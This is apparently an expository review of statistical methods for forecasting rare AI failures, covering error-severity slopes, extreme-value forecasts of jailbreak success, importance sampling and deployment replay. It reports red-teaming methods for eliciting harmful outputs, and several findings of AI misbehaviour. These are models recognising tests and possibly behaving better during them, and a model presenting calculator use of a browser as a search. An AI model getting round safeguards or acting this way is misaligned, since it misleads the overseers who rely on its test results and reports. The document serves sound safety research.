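Incidents without any injury still predicted deaths after the adjustment, though only slightly, with a factor of 1.02 per incident. This gives Heinrich little support, because mines must report explosions, roof falls and long-burning fires even when nobody is hurt, and any of these could have killed someone. A scale based on injuries does not capture that danger. The choice of scale also affected the other results. When Yorio and Moore graded mines by total working days lost or restricted, those with more than 100 days had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year as mines with none, even after adjusting for hours worked.

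### The Gutenberg–Richter law

Earthquakes have a much more regular relation between small and large events. In 1944 the seismologists Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter published a study of Californian earthquakes that led to the law

$$\log_{10} N(M \ge m) = a - bm,$$

where $N$ is the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude $m$ in a given region and period. The constant $a$ sets the overall level of activity, and $b$ sets how fast the numbers fall as magnitude rises. In active regions $b$ is usually close to 1, so earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more are about a tenth as common as those of magnitude 3 or more.

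This is an exponential distribution in magnitude, but magnitude is itself a logarithm. The energy $E$ of an earthquake follows roughly

$$\log_{10} E = 1.5m + \text{constant},$$

so one more unit of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy. Solving for $m$ and substituting it into the law gives

$$N(\text{energy} \ge E) \propto E^{-2b/3},$$

which is a power law with a tail index of $2b/3$. For $b = 1$ the index is about 0.67, low enough for the fitted mean energy to be infinite. The same earthquakes therefore have a thin-tailed distribution of magnitudes and a very heavy-tailed distribution of energies.

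Wang replaced magnitude with a severity score from 0 to 4 for each answer a language model gives. A correct answer scores 0. A wrong middle name scores about 1, a wrong year for a major event about 2, and the wrong law in answer to a legal question about 3. Answers in which the model confidently invents facts, such as a court case that never took place, score 3.5 or 4.

We could infer a power law in harm from these scores only if we knew that each extra point multiplies the harm by a fixed factor $k$. The tail index would then be $b/\log_{10} k$. With $b = 1$, the index would be 3.3 if a point doubles the harm, 1 if it multiplies it by 10, and 0.5 if it multiplies it by 100. If harm instead rises in proportion to the score, it has an exponential distribution, which has no heavy tail.

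Nobody has measured $k$, and there may be no such number. The scale measures how wrong an answer is and whether the model made it up, not how the answer affects the reader. Wang writes that a wrong date and a fabricated court opinion have consequences that differ by orders of magnitude, which is plausible for a lawyer preparing a case. But a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose can kill a patient, so it can do more harm than an invented novel, which may only waste a librarian's time.

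### Measuring the slope for language models

Wang gave 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). A language model had written the questions, which covered eight subjects and five levels of difficulty. Two other language models scored each answer in half-point steps. Wang averaged their scores if they were within a point of each other, and otherwise added a third judge and took the median.

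To estimate $b$, Wang used a standard formula from seismology,

$$\hat b = \frac{\log_{10} e}{\bar m - m_{\min} + \delta/2},$$

where $m_{\min}$ is the lowest score included, $\bar m$ is the average of all scores at or above it, and $\delta$ is the distance between neighbouring scores, here 0.5. On a subset of 4,000 questions, for example, the model Ministral 14B gave 56 answers with a score of 2.5, 14 with a score of 3 and 3 with a score of 3.5. Their average is 2.64, so with a cutoff of 2.5 the slope is 0.434/(0.137 + 0.25), or about 1.12. A smaller $b$ means that relatively more of the errors above the cutoff are severe.

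The formula assumes that scores above the cutoff follow an exponential distribution, as earthquake magnitudes do. When Wang compared five families of curves over all positive scores, an exponential fitted best for only 4 of the 21 models. A stretched exponential fitted best for 13, a truncated power law for 4 and a pure power law for none. Wang classes the 17 non-exponential distributions as heavy-tailed, but a distribution can also be non-exponential because it falls faster, and the slopes suggest that these do. For Llama 3.1 8B, the slope $b$ was 0.57 with a cutoff of 0.5, 0.74 with a cutoff of 1.5 and 1.00 with the cutoff that Wang's software selected. Its most severe errors were therefore rarer than its milder errors would suggest, partly because no answer can score above 4.

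Because $b$ depends on the cutoff, a fair comparison between two models needs the same cutoff for both. In Wang's main example, the software chose a cutoff of 0.5 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 2.5 for Ministral 14B. Both models answered 58.6% of the questions wrongly, but Wang reports a $b$ of 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral, which suggests that DeepSeek's errors are much worse. With a cutoff of 1.5 for both models, applying the formula to the published counts gives 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.80 for Ministral. With a cutoff of 2.5, it gives 0.93 and 1.12, a difference no larger than its standard error. Each model gave 17 answers that scored 3 or more.

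Other pairs of models do seem to differ. Wang looked for pairs with similar error rates whose 95% confidence intervals for $b$ did not overlap, and found 27 when every model had a cutoff of 2.5. At a cutoff of 3, only 2 pairs remained, partly because so few answers score that high. The paper's headline figure, 85 of 210 pairs, comes from what Wang calls human-consensus scores. However, human raters scored only 519 answers, and Wang does not explain how their ratings became scores for the more than 186,000 others.

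### Larger models and unreliable judges

*ERRORQUAKE* claims that larger models have heavier severity tails. Among the 14 dense models, which use all their parameters for every word, Wang found a correlation of −0.56 between size and $b$. The table shows the results when all 14 share a cutoff. The last two rows come from applying Wang's formula to the published counts.

| Cutoff | Correlation between model size and $b$ |
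|---|---|
| chosen separately for each model | −0.56 |
| 0.5 for all | +0.79 |
| 1.5 for all | +0.84 |
| 2.5 for all | about +0.7 |
| 3 for all | about +0.3 |

The negative correlation seems to come from mixing cutoffs. For five of the six smallest models the software chose a cutoff of 3, where slopes are steep, and for two of the largest it chose 0.5, where they are shallow. Wang noticed that the correlation changes sign at the two low cutoffs and suggested that larger models make fewer small errors, so the slope is steep among mild errors, but that a higher proportion of their worst errors are fabrications, so it is shallow among severe ones. The high cutoffs do not support this, since the correlation is positive there too.

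The positive correlations are also doubtful, because the smallest models often had only one judge. For Phi-3.5-mini, only 95 of 4,000 answers have a score from the second judge. Averaging two judges' scores produces many half-point scores and pulls extreme scores towards the middle, whereas a single judge mostly gives whole numbers. In the published counts, the share of errors scoring exactly 1.5, among those scoring at least 1.5, was below 13% for five of the six smallest dense models and between 46% and 57% for the other nine. Missing second scores may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of model size. Wang also reports a correlation of −0.86 from human ratings, but those slopes are very imprecise because each model had only about 35 rated answers.

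Even when both judges gave a score, they often disagreed. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, individual judges reached 0.37, compared with 0.66 for individual human raters. The judges were also too harsh. An expert who reviewed 340 answers with a score of 2 thought a third of them deserved 0 or 0.5, and this share ranged from 15% to 55% across models. In a pilot with 100 answers, a human rater agreed with only 18% of the judges' scores of 2.5 or more. The judges' counts of severe errors may therefore be about five times too high, and more inflated for some models than for others.

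The ranking of models by $b$ also depends on fine distinctions between scores. When Wang merged the nine levels into five, the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.16. Yet the human rater in the pilot could reliably tell apart only six of the nine levels.

Counting severe errors avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require a slope. Wang used counts to find 58 pairs of models with similar error rates but significantly different rates of answers scoring 3 or more. Counts can also distinguish models with the same $b$, which measures how quickly errors become rarer as severity increases. Two models can have the same $b$ even if one makes far more errors at every level above the cutoff. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B both have a $b$ of 1.00, but about 39 of Llama's 4,000 answers scored 3 or more, compared with about 14 of Mistral's.

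### From easy questions to hard ones

The closest test of Heinrich's idea in *ERRORQUAKE* used mild errors on easy questions to predict severe errors on hard ones. Wang fitted $b$ for each model on the two easiest levels, extended the line up to a score of 3, and compared the result with the number of answers scoring 3 or more on the two hardest levels. Wang had set two criteria in advance: a correlation of at least 0.75 between the predicted and actual rankings of the models, and at least 65% of the predicted counts within a factor of 1.5 of the actual counts.

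The method failed both tests. The rank correlation was 0.443, and only 4 of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5. The other 17 were all too low. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2.5 raised the rank correlation to 0.637, but only one predicted count was then within a factor of 1.5.

To find out why, Wang fitted the slopes again, separately for easy and hard questions. The average slopes were almost the same, 0.92 for easy questions and 0.96 for hard ones, and about as many models had a steeper slope on easy questions as on hard ones. Wang concluded that hard questions raise the line without changing its slope. If they multiply the number of errors at every severity by some factor $c$, then $\log_{10} N$ rises by $\log_{10} c$ everywhere. A line fitted to easy questions then has the right slope for hard questions but sits too low, and $c$ can't be estimated from the easy questions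 alone. Similarly, a seismologist who knows $b$ from a quiet region can't use it alone to predict the number of earthquakes in a busy one, where $a$ is higher.

This explains why the predictions were too low, but not why the ranking was so poor. If hard questions multiplied every model's errors by the same factor, the order of the models would not change. So either the factor differs between models, the individual slopes change, or the estimates are very noisy. The slopes on easy and hard questions differed by only 0.04 on average, but the standard deviation of this difference across models was 0.22. Between scores of 0.5 and 3, a slope error of that size changes the predicted count by a factor of more than three.

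Comparisons between models also become unreliable when the subject changes. There was almost no agreement across models on which of the eight subjects had the shallowest slopes, so a slope measured on history questions would be a poor basis for choosing a legal assistant. The study supports comparing models on the same questions, with the same judges and the same cutoff. It doesn't provide a reliable way to predict severe errors under harder conditions, let alone catastrophes too severe for the scale to measure.

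As with workplace injuries, part of the difficulty may be that small and large errors have different causes. The three human raters sorted the errors in the 519 answers they rated into six types. Of the mildest errors, 71% were retrieval errors, in which the model gets a fact wrong, and none were fabrications. Among errors scoring 2 or more, 14% were retrieval errors and 39% were fabrications. This difference is partly built into the scale, because the two highest scores are reserved for invented content. The types also describe errors in the answers, not their causes inside the model.

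Heinrich's 1929 complaint applies here too. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) point out that benchmarks show when a model fails but not why, since a wrong answer may come from a calculation slip, a formatting problem or a mistake in the test itself. Their tool, ErrorMap, sorts a model's errors by source. For a developer, the sources of errors matter more than the slope. Better reference material might lower a model's error rate by removing many wrong dates and middle names, but the developer would have to count invented court cases separately to find out whether the model had stopped producing those too.

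## Can a small test forecast failures among millions of queries?

Wang's forecasts failed when the questions became harder. A test can also mislead when the number of questions grows, even if they get no harder. Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 queries and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, a test of that size would still show no failures about 5% of the time, so the developer can't confidently rule out a rate close to 0.3%. People send language models billions of queries a day, and at that rate a billion queries would produce three million failures. If the rate were one in a million, the test would almost certainly find no failures, but a billion queries would produce about a thousand.

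Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed forecasting such failures from queries that came close to causing one. Most of their forecasts for the worst query in a larger set were within a factor of ten. Later work on other models found that the method can be far too optimistic, even when the larger set is only eight times the size of the test.

### From pass or fail to a probability

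Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal on the first try may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, therefore measure a query's elicitation probability $p$, the probability that it makes the model produce a given unwanted behaviour. If one query has a $p$ of 1 in 100 and another has a $p$ of 1 in a billion, a test that takes one answer from each will probably record two passes. Their elicitation probabilities show that the first query is ten million times as likely to produce the behaviour.

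They forecast three quantities from these probabilities. The worst-query risk is the largest $p$ among $n$ queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose $p$ exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If each of a million queries has a $p$ of one in a million, the aggregate risk is 63%, although no single query is dangerous.

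The method converts each $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

with natural logarithms. A $p$ of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has −1.53, 50% has 0.37 and 90% has 2.25. Scores have no upper or lower limit, so any forecast score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1. Extending a trend in $p$ itself could give a probability above 1.

### A straight line through the ten worst queries

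Extreme value theory studies the largest values in a sample, and hydrologists use it to estimate floods bigger than any on record. Its central theorem is that, as $n$ grows, the suitably rescaled distribution of the largest of $n$ independent values can settle into only three families. Values with a power-law tail lead to the Fréchet family, and values that approach a fixed ceiling in a regular way lead to the Weibull family. Tails that fall roughly exponentially lead to the Gumbel family, and Jones and colleagues assume that the scores have tails of this kind.

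For a Gumbel distribution with location $\mu$ and scale $\beta$, the survival function is

$$S(x) = 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}.$$

When $x$ is large, $\varepsilon$ is small and $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$ is almost equal to $\varepsilon$. Taking logarithms gives $\log S(x) \approx -x/\beta + \mu/\beta$, which is a straight line. The method therefore assumes that for high scores

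$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

where the slope $a$ is negative. It estimates $a$ and $b$ by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

Let $Q$ be the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, so that $S(Q) = 1/n$. Then

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = aQ + b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

The expression $\log n - b$ in the last step of the published paper has a sign error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with the correct sign.

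Suppose the slope is −2 and the worst of 100 test queries has a $p$ of one in a million. Its score is −2.63 and $\log 100$ is 4.61, so $b$ is −4.61 − 5.25, or −9.86. For 1,000 queries, $\log n$ is 6.91 and the formula gives a score of −1.47, which is a $p$ of about 1.3%. For 10,000 queries, a hundred times as many as in the test, the score is −0.32, and the forecast is that the worst query will fail about 25% of the time.

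The rise is this steep because the line implies a power law. Converting the forecast score back gives

$$-\log p = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a},$$

so with a slope of −2, each tenfold increase in $n$ divides $-\log p$ by the square root of 10. The worst $p$ goes from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-1.9}$ and then to $10^{-0.6}$. The table shows how much depends on the slope if the worst of 100 queries always has a $p$ of one in a million.

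| Slope $a$ | forecast worst of 1,000 | of 10,000 | of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25% | 87% | 99% |
| −2 | 1.3% | 25% | 65% |
| −3 | 0.16% | 5.1% | 25% |

With only ten points, the estimated slope can easily be wrong by a third.

Jones and colleagues use an analogy with training to suggest why the scores might have a Gumbel tail. A language model's average error in predicting text, measured as $-\log p$, falls as a power law when developers use more computing power. Choosing the worst of $n$ queries is a kind of optimisation too, so perhaps $-\log p$ for the worst query falls in the same way. This is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't show that the tail must be Gumbel. Even a Gumbel limit wouldn't guarantee that the log survival function is a straight line. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, normally distributed scores also belong to the Gumbel family, yet their log survival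 function keeps curving, and the error from ignoring the curve can grow with the length of the extrapolation.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. For each request, a language model wrote up to 100,000 queries meant to elicit the information. The researchers randomly split these into tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both (before training as assistants), all of which were already ageing in early 2025.

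The forecast of the worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, it was 86%. The 86% comes from at most 76 forecasts, because 100,000 queries can be split this way only once for each request and model.

The lognormal baseline used for comparison fits a normal curve to all the scores and estimates the tail from it. Ordinary queries determine most of the curve's shape. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

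| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail method | lognormal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| worst-query risk, misuse | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| behaviour frequency, misuse | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| aggregate risk, misuse (tests of 1,000) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| behaviour frequency, misaligned actions | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, even though 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average, which is too far off to be useful.

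The direction of an error also matters. Parulekar and Liu (2026), who estimate rare outputs from a network's internal activity in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that underestimates can miss real failures, while overestimates waste auditing effort. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the lognormal baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate the risk. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the usual way of estimating how rare each test score is makes the fitted line too steep on average, which raises the forecasts and may explain this tendency.

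For most of these tests, $p$ was the probability of one exact sentence containing the information. The researchers could compute this in a single pass through the model, but a harmful answer can take many other forms. So they also ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checking them for a key term. On average, the forecast for the worst query was off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 when assuming that the deployment would be no worse than the test. When no test query had a $p$ above 50% but some deployment query did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time, though that figure doesn't account for false alarms.

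A further experiment used ordinary instructions instead of attempts at misuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. When no prompt in the test had reached a 50% probability, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the baseline. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does when it can act.

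Imprecise forecasts can still help with decisions. Jones and colleagues asked whether a tester with a fixed budget should generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. Following the forecast gave the right choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. That rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of a hundred.

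None of these experiments came near the scale of real use. The researchers simulated at most 500,000 queries, by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000. Forecasting from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating over six orders of magnitude, twice as far as they checked.

### Queries of a kind the test lacks

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

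In one example, the researchers fitted the line to 250 prompts and used it to forecast the worst of 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They picked this example to illustrate a large error, but eight of the 40 sets of prompts had larger underestimates. The two groups came from a random split of the same set, so a change in the kinds of prompts people send can't explain the error.

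Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into three parts. The first is noise, because the top scores in a small test vary by luck. The second is curvature, because the true scores rise above the line if the tail is heavier than an exponential. The third comes from a rare kind of query that appears in deployment but not in the test. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that reliably defeats the model's safeguards. A test of 1,000 queries will miss the trick about 90% of the time, and the line will then describe only the queries without it. A million queries will include the trick about 100 times.

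A more flexible curve can account for curvature but not for a kind of query missing from the test set. Even a test set that looks almost identical to real use may not be good enough. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of scores can be arbitrarily close on standard measures of overall difference and still have one-in-$n$ scores that are arbitrarily far apart, for large enough $n$. Their proof adds very high scores to one set, with a share of $2/n$, which hardly affects the overall comparison but determines that set's one-in-$n$ score.

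This may also explain why Jones and colleagues had better results. All their queries for a given request came from one model following one set of instructions, so the worst were probably more extreme versions of the rest. Real prompts are more varied. Heinrich's triangle had a similar weakness, because minor accidents help predict deaths only if the two share causes.

The forecast does not explain why any query succeeds. The slope $a$ summarises how quickly a larger sample turns up more dangerous queries, but many different weaknesses in a model could produce the same slope. A forecast that keeps coming true is modest evidence that the worst queries exploit the same weaknesses as the near misses. A developer would have to examine the queries and the model to identify those weaknesses.

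Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead of the forecast. During training they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test and a large deployment, and adjusted the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the test to the deployment. In two artificial settings this cut the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60, and also lowered the worst-case risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. But the training needs examples of the rare queries, so it can't be expected to help with a trick that nobody has thought of.

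### Sampling rare failures on purpose

Measuring a small $p$ by simple repetition takes many answers to the same query, such as tens of thousands when $p$ is one in 10,000. Rare-event sampling needs fewer because it makes the failure more common and then corrects the estimate for that change.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample answers $x$ from this altered model and weight each by how much less likely it was under the original:

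$$p = \text{average of } \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x)} \times h(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is 1 if a judge model considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. If 20% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each is a thousand times less likely under the original, then $p$ is 0.2/1,000, or one in 5,000. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than simple repetition. It requires access to the model's weights, and its estimates inherit the judge's mistakes.

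These estimates can change greatly with a request's wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, $p$ was about one in eight million in the original wording and 28% in the most dangerous rewording. Testing each request in only one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

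They then used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst-query risk in the other 70%, and the forecasts closely matched the actual risk. This was an easy test of extrapolation, because the second set was little more than twice as large as the first. The 25 versions of each request were split at random, so nearly every request in the second set also had a version in the first. The experiment therefore supports forecasts about new wordings of known requests, but not about new kinds of request.

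In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate how often a very small model, trained on simple children's stories, would write something very hard to read. Their method cuts a finished story at some point, lets the model write a new ending, and then accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours difficult text. After millions of steps, they correct for this bias to recover the probabilities under normal use.

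By generating about as much text as 4.2 million ordinary samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could reach. For the smallest probabilities, the estimates were reliable only to roughly the right order of magnitude, since some changed by nearly their own size when the researchers doubled the number of steps. The sampling also produced examples of the rare texts. Many of the hardest to read were long strings of a repeated syllable, which the readability formula treats as extremely long words. These examples show what the failure looks like and suggest that counting repetitions is a simple way to catch it, while a forecast from a fitted line gives only a number.

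The main results are for a single opening sentence, so they cover random variation in a model's answers but not the variety of users' queries. The method also needs a measure that rises gradually towards the failure. Reading difficulty rises this way, but a dangerous answer may have no obvious intermediate stages.

For newer models, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, sampled queries instead of answers. They studied excessively long and repetitive output in ten open-weight models, and excessive length in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their method keeps the queries whose results are bad enough to pass a threshold, makes small changes to them, and repeats this with stricter thresholds. If 10% of queries pass the first threshold, 10% of those pass the second, and 20% of those reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1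 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. The method could produce an estimate with as few as 200 queries.

These probabilities apply to artificial prompts, which the method assembles from the vocabulary of a separate language model. Using a different model for this step changed the estimates substantially. Eshra and colleagues present the estimates as a way to compare models under the same conditions and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

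### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has a more direct way to make test queries resemble real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that users had with an older model, delete its last reply and have the new model write another. Automated graders then count the failures, which requires no assumption about the shape of the tail.

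OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecasts of failure rates with the rates observed after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each failure rate would stay as it had been for the previous model. However, they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

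The large errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product. Changes in what users asked mattered less, and would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5. That is encouraging for forecasts that assume stable queries, but the evidence comes from successive versions of one chatbot, released over several months. Attacks are harder to forecast because if someone finds a wording that works and shares it, the next thousand queries are no longer independent draws from the old distribution.

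Forecasts also assume that a model behaves in the test as it will in use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones. A model that can recognise a test could behave better during it, and a forecast based on its scores would then predict too few failures among a billion queries.

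Replaying conversations removes most of these clues, but it can't reliably find very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for the oversampling, which would be importance sampling applied to queries. Even that would miss failures that depend on a new model's new abilities if earlier users had no reason to make requests that need those abilities.

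## Why does the failure rate over repeated attempts follow a power law?

Researchers can look for rare behaviour by testing many different queries or by trying the same query many times. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially with $k$. When $p = 1/2$, this chance is about 0.2% after 9 attempts and about one in a million after 20. Yet when researchers averaged over many problems, the failure rate fell far more slowly, as a power of $k$.

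*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the power law by differences between problems. After many attempts, most of the remaining failures are on a few problems that the model almost never solves, so the average failure rate falls only as fast as the failure rate on those problems.

### A uniform spread of success rates

Suppose the success rates in a large set of problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that all $k$ attempts fail is then

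$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

So 10% of the problems remain unsolved after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. No single problem follows this pattern. After 9 attempts, a problem with a 50% success rate per attempt has a 0.2% chance of being unsolved, while one with a 1% success rate still has a 91% chance.

The average falls slowly because the easy problems drop out first. At the start, the average success rate is 50%. Among problems that have survived 9 attempts it is 1/11, or about 9%, and among those that have survived 99 it is about 1%. Each new attempt therefore solves a smaller share of what is left, although the model's chance on any given problem never changes. (A mixture of hazard rates can cause a similar slowdown over time.)

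The share of problems still unsolved after $k$ attempts is the probability that a randomly chosen problem needs more than $k$ attempts. If the problems' per-attempt success rates are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, this probability falls roughly as $1/k$ for large $k$. The average number of attempts needed is therefore infinite, even though half of the problems need only one.

### The general result

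Let $f(p)$ be the density of success rates across problems. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that for large $k$ the average failure rate falls as $k^{-b}$ if $f(p)$ behaves like $Cp^{b-1}$ near zero, where $C$ is a constant. (This $b$ has nothing to do with the severity slope.) The proof is short in outline, and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a compact version. When $p$ is small, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$, and substituting $u = kp$ gives

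$$\int_0^\infty Cp^{b-1}e^{-kp}\,dp = Ck^{-b}\int_0^\infty u^{b-1}e^{-u}\,du = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma(b)$, the gamma function, is just a number once $b$ is fixed.

$k$ attempts solve nearly all problems with success rates well above $1/k$ and hardly any with rates well below it, so the failure rate is roughly the share of problems with success rates below $1/k$. Making ten times as many attempts lowers that cutoff by a factor of ten. If the density of success rates $p$ near zero is $Cp^{b-1}$, the share of problems below the cutoff shrinks by a factor of $10^b$, whatever the cutoff was before.

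Conversely, if every tenfold increase in attempts divides the failure rate by $10^b$, then every tenfold reduction in the cutoff must divide the share of problems below it by $10^b$, which requires a density like $p^{b-1}$. The theorem assumes that the density doesn't oscillate wildly near zero and that no group of problems has a success rate of exactly zero. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that if such a group exists, the failure rate levels off at that group's share of the problems.

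The beta distribution is a convenient family for trying this out. Its density is proportional to $p^{b-1}(1-p)^{c-1}$, and the average failure rate approaches

$$\frac{\Gamma(b+c)}{\Gamma(c)}\,k^{-b}.$$

The second parameter, $c$, describes the easy end of the range and affects only the constant in front of the power law. The table compares three beta distributions, each with $c = 1$, to a set of identical problems.

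| Success rates | $b$ | unsolved after 9 attempts | after 99 | after 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all equal to 50% | none | 0.2% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| density $2p$ (few hard problems) | 2 | 1.8% | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| uniform | 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| density $1/(2\sqrt p)$ (many hard problems) | 0.5 | 28% | 8.9% | 2.8% |

Differences between problems do not always produce a power law. If success rates are uniform between 10% and 100%, the failure rate after $k$ attempts falls at least as fast as $0.9^k$. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adds an intermediate case in which very hard problems exist but are extremely scarce. If the density of problems with success rate $p$ shrinks like $e^{-c/p}$ near zero, the failure rate falls faster than any power of $k$ but more slowly than an exponential.

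### Mathematics problems and harmful requests

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on two existing data sets. In the first, Bradley Brown and colleagues had given language models 10,000 independent attempts at each of 128 competition mathematics problems. Schaeffer and colleagues used the results for seven open Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The fitted exponents rose with model size, from 0.19 to 0.37, and the success rates piled up near zero, as the theorem requires.

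They also plotted each problem separately and found that its failure rate fell exponentially. This is weaker evidence that the attempts were independent than it seems. For each problem, the standard estimator counts the successes in $n$ attempts and computes the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no successes. As long as $k$ is much smaller than $n$, that share falls roughly exponentially as $k$ grows for any number of successes, even if they all came in one streak. The better reason to believe the attempts were independent is that Brown and colleagues drew each one afresh.

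The theorem describes the limit in which few failures remain, so it does not directly explain a straight line for a model that still fails at most problems. The fitted curve for the smallest Pythia model leaves about 74% of the problems unsolved after 10,000 attempts, compared with 13% for the largest. The power laws were also fitted to the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is nearly the same as the failure rate only when failures are rare (at a failure rate of 5%, it is 0.051).

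The second data set came from John Hughes and colleagues, who repeatedly tried to get models to comply with 159 harmful requests. Here an attempt succeeds when the model's safeguards fail, so $p$ is an elicitation probability. For six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the negative logarithm of the average success rate again followed a power law, with exponents between 0.26 and 0.49. Hughes and colleagues worked in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success or after 10,000 attempts, so the attempts were not quite a fixed number of independent draws. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the correction needed as minor.

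The failure rate of a seventh model, Llama 3 8B, fell faster than any power law, and the model eventually complied with every request. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of requests with very low elicitation probabilities. Compliance with all 159 requests would not be enough to show this, because even if the probabilities were spread uniformly, there would be about a 98% chance that 10,000 attempts per request would succeed on every one. The measured probabilities are better evidence, since they did not cluster near zero as they did for the other models. The same explanation therefore accounts for both the power laws and the exception.

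### Estimating the exponent with fewer attempts

The usual way to find the exponent is to plot the average against $k$ on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a curve to the success rates of the individual problems and calculate the exponent from the curve's shape near zero. Problems with success rates of one in 100,000 and one in a million will probably both show no successes in 10,000 attempts, so their rates are hard to distinguish. The researchers put all such problems into one bin and find the curve that best fits the number of problems in each bin, which doesn't require knowing the exact success rates of the problems in this one.

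On artificial data with a known exponent, the new estimator's relative error was about a tenth of the straight-line method's, and it needed 100 to 10,000 times less computing to be equally accurate. That is a large saving, but the artificial data did follow a power law. On the real mathematics data, whose true exponent is unknown, the two methods roughly agreed when given all the attempts.

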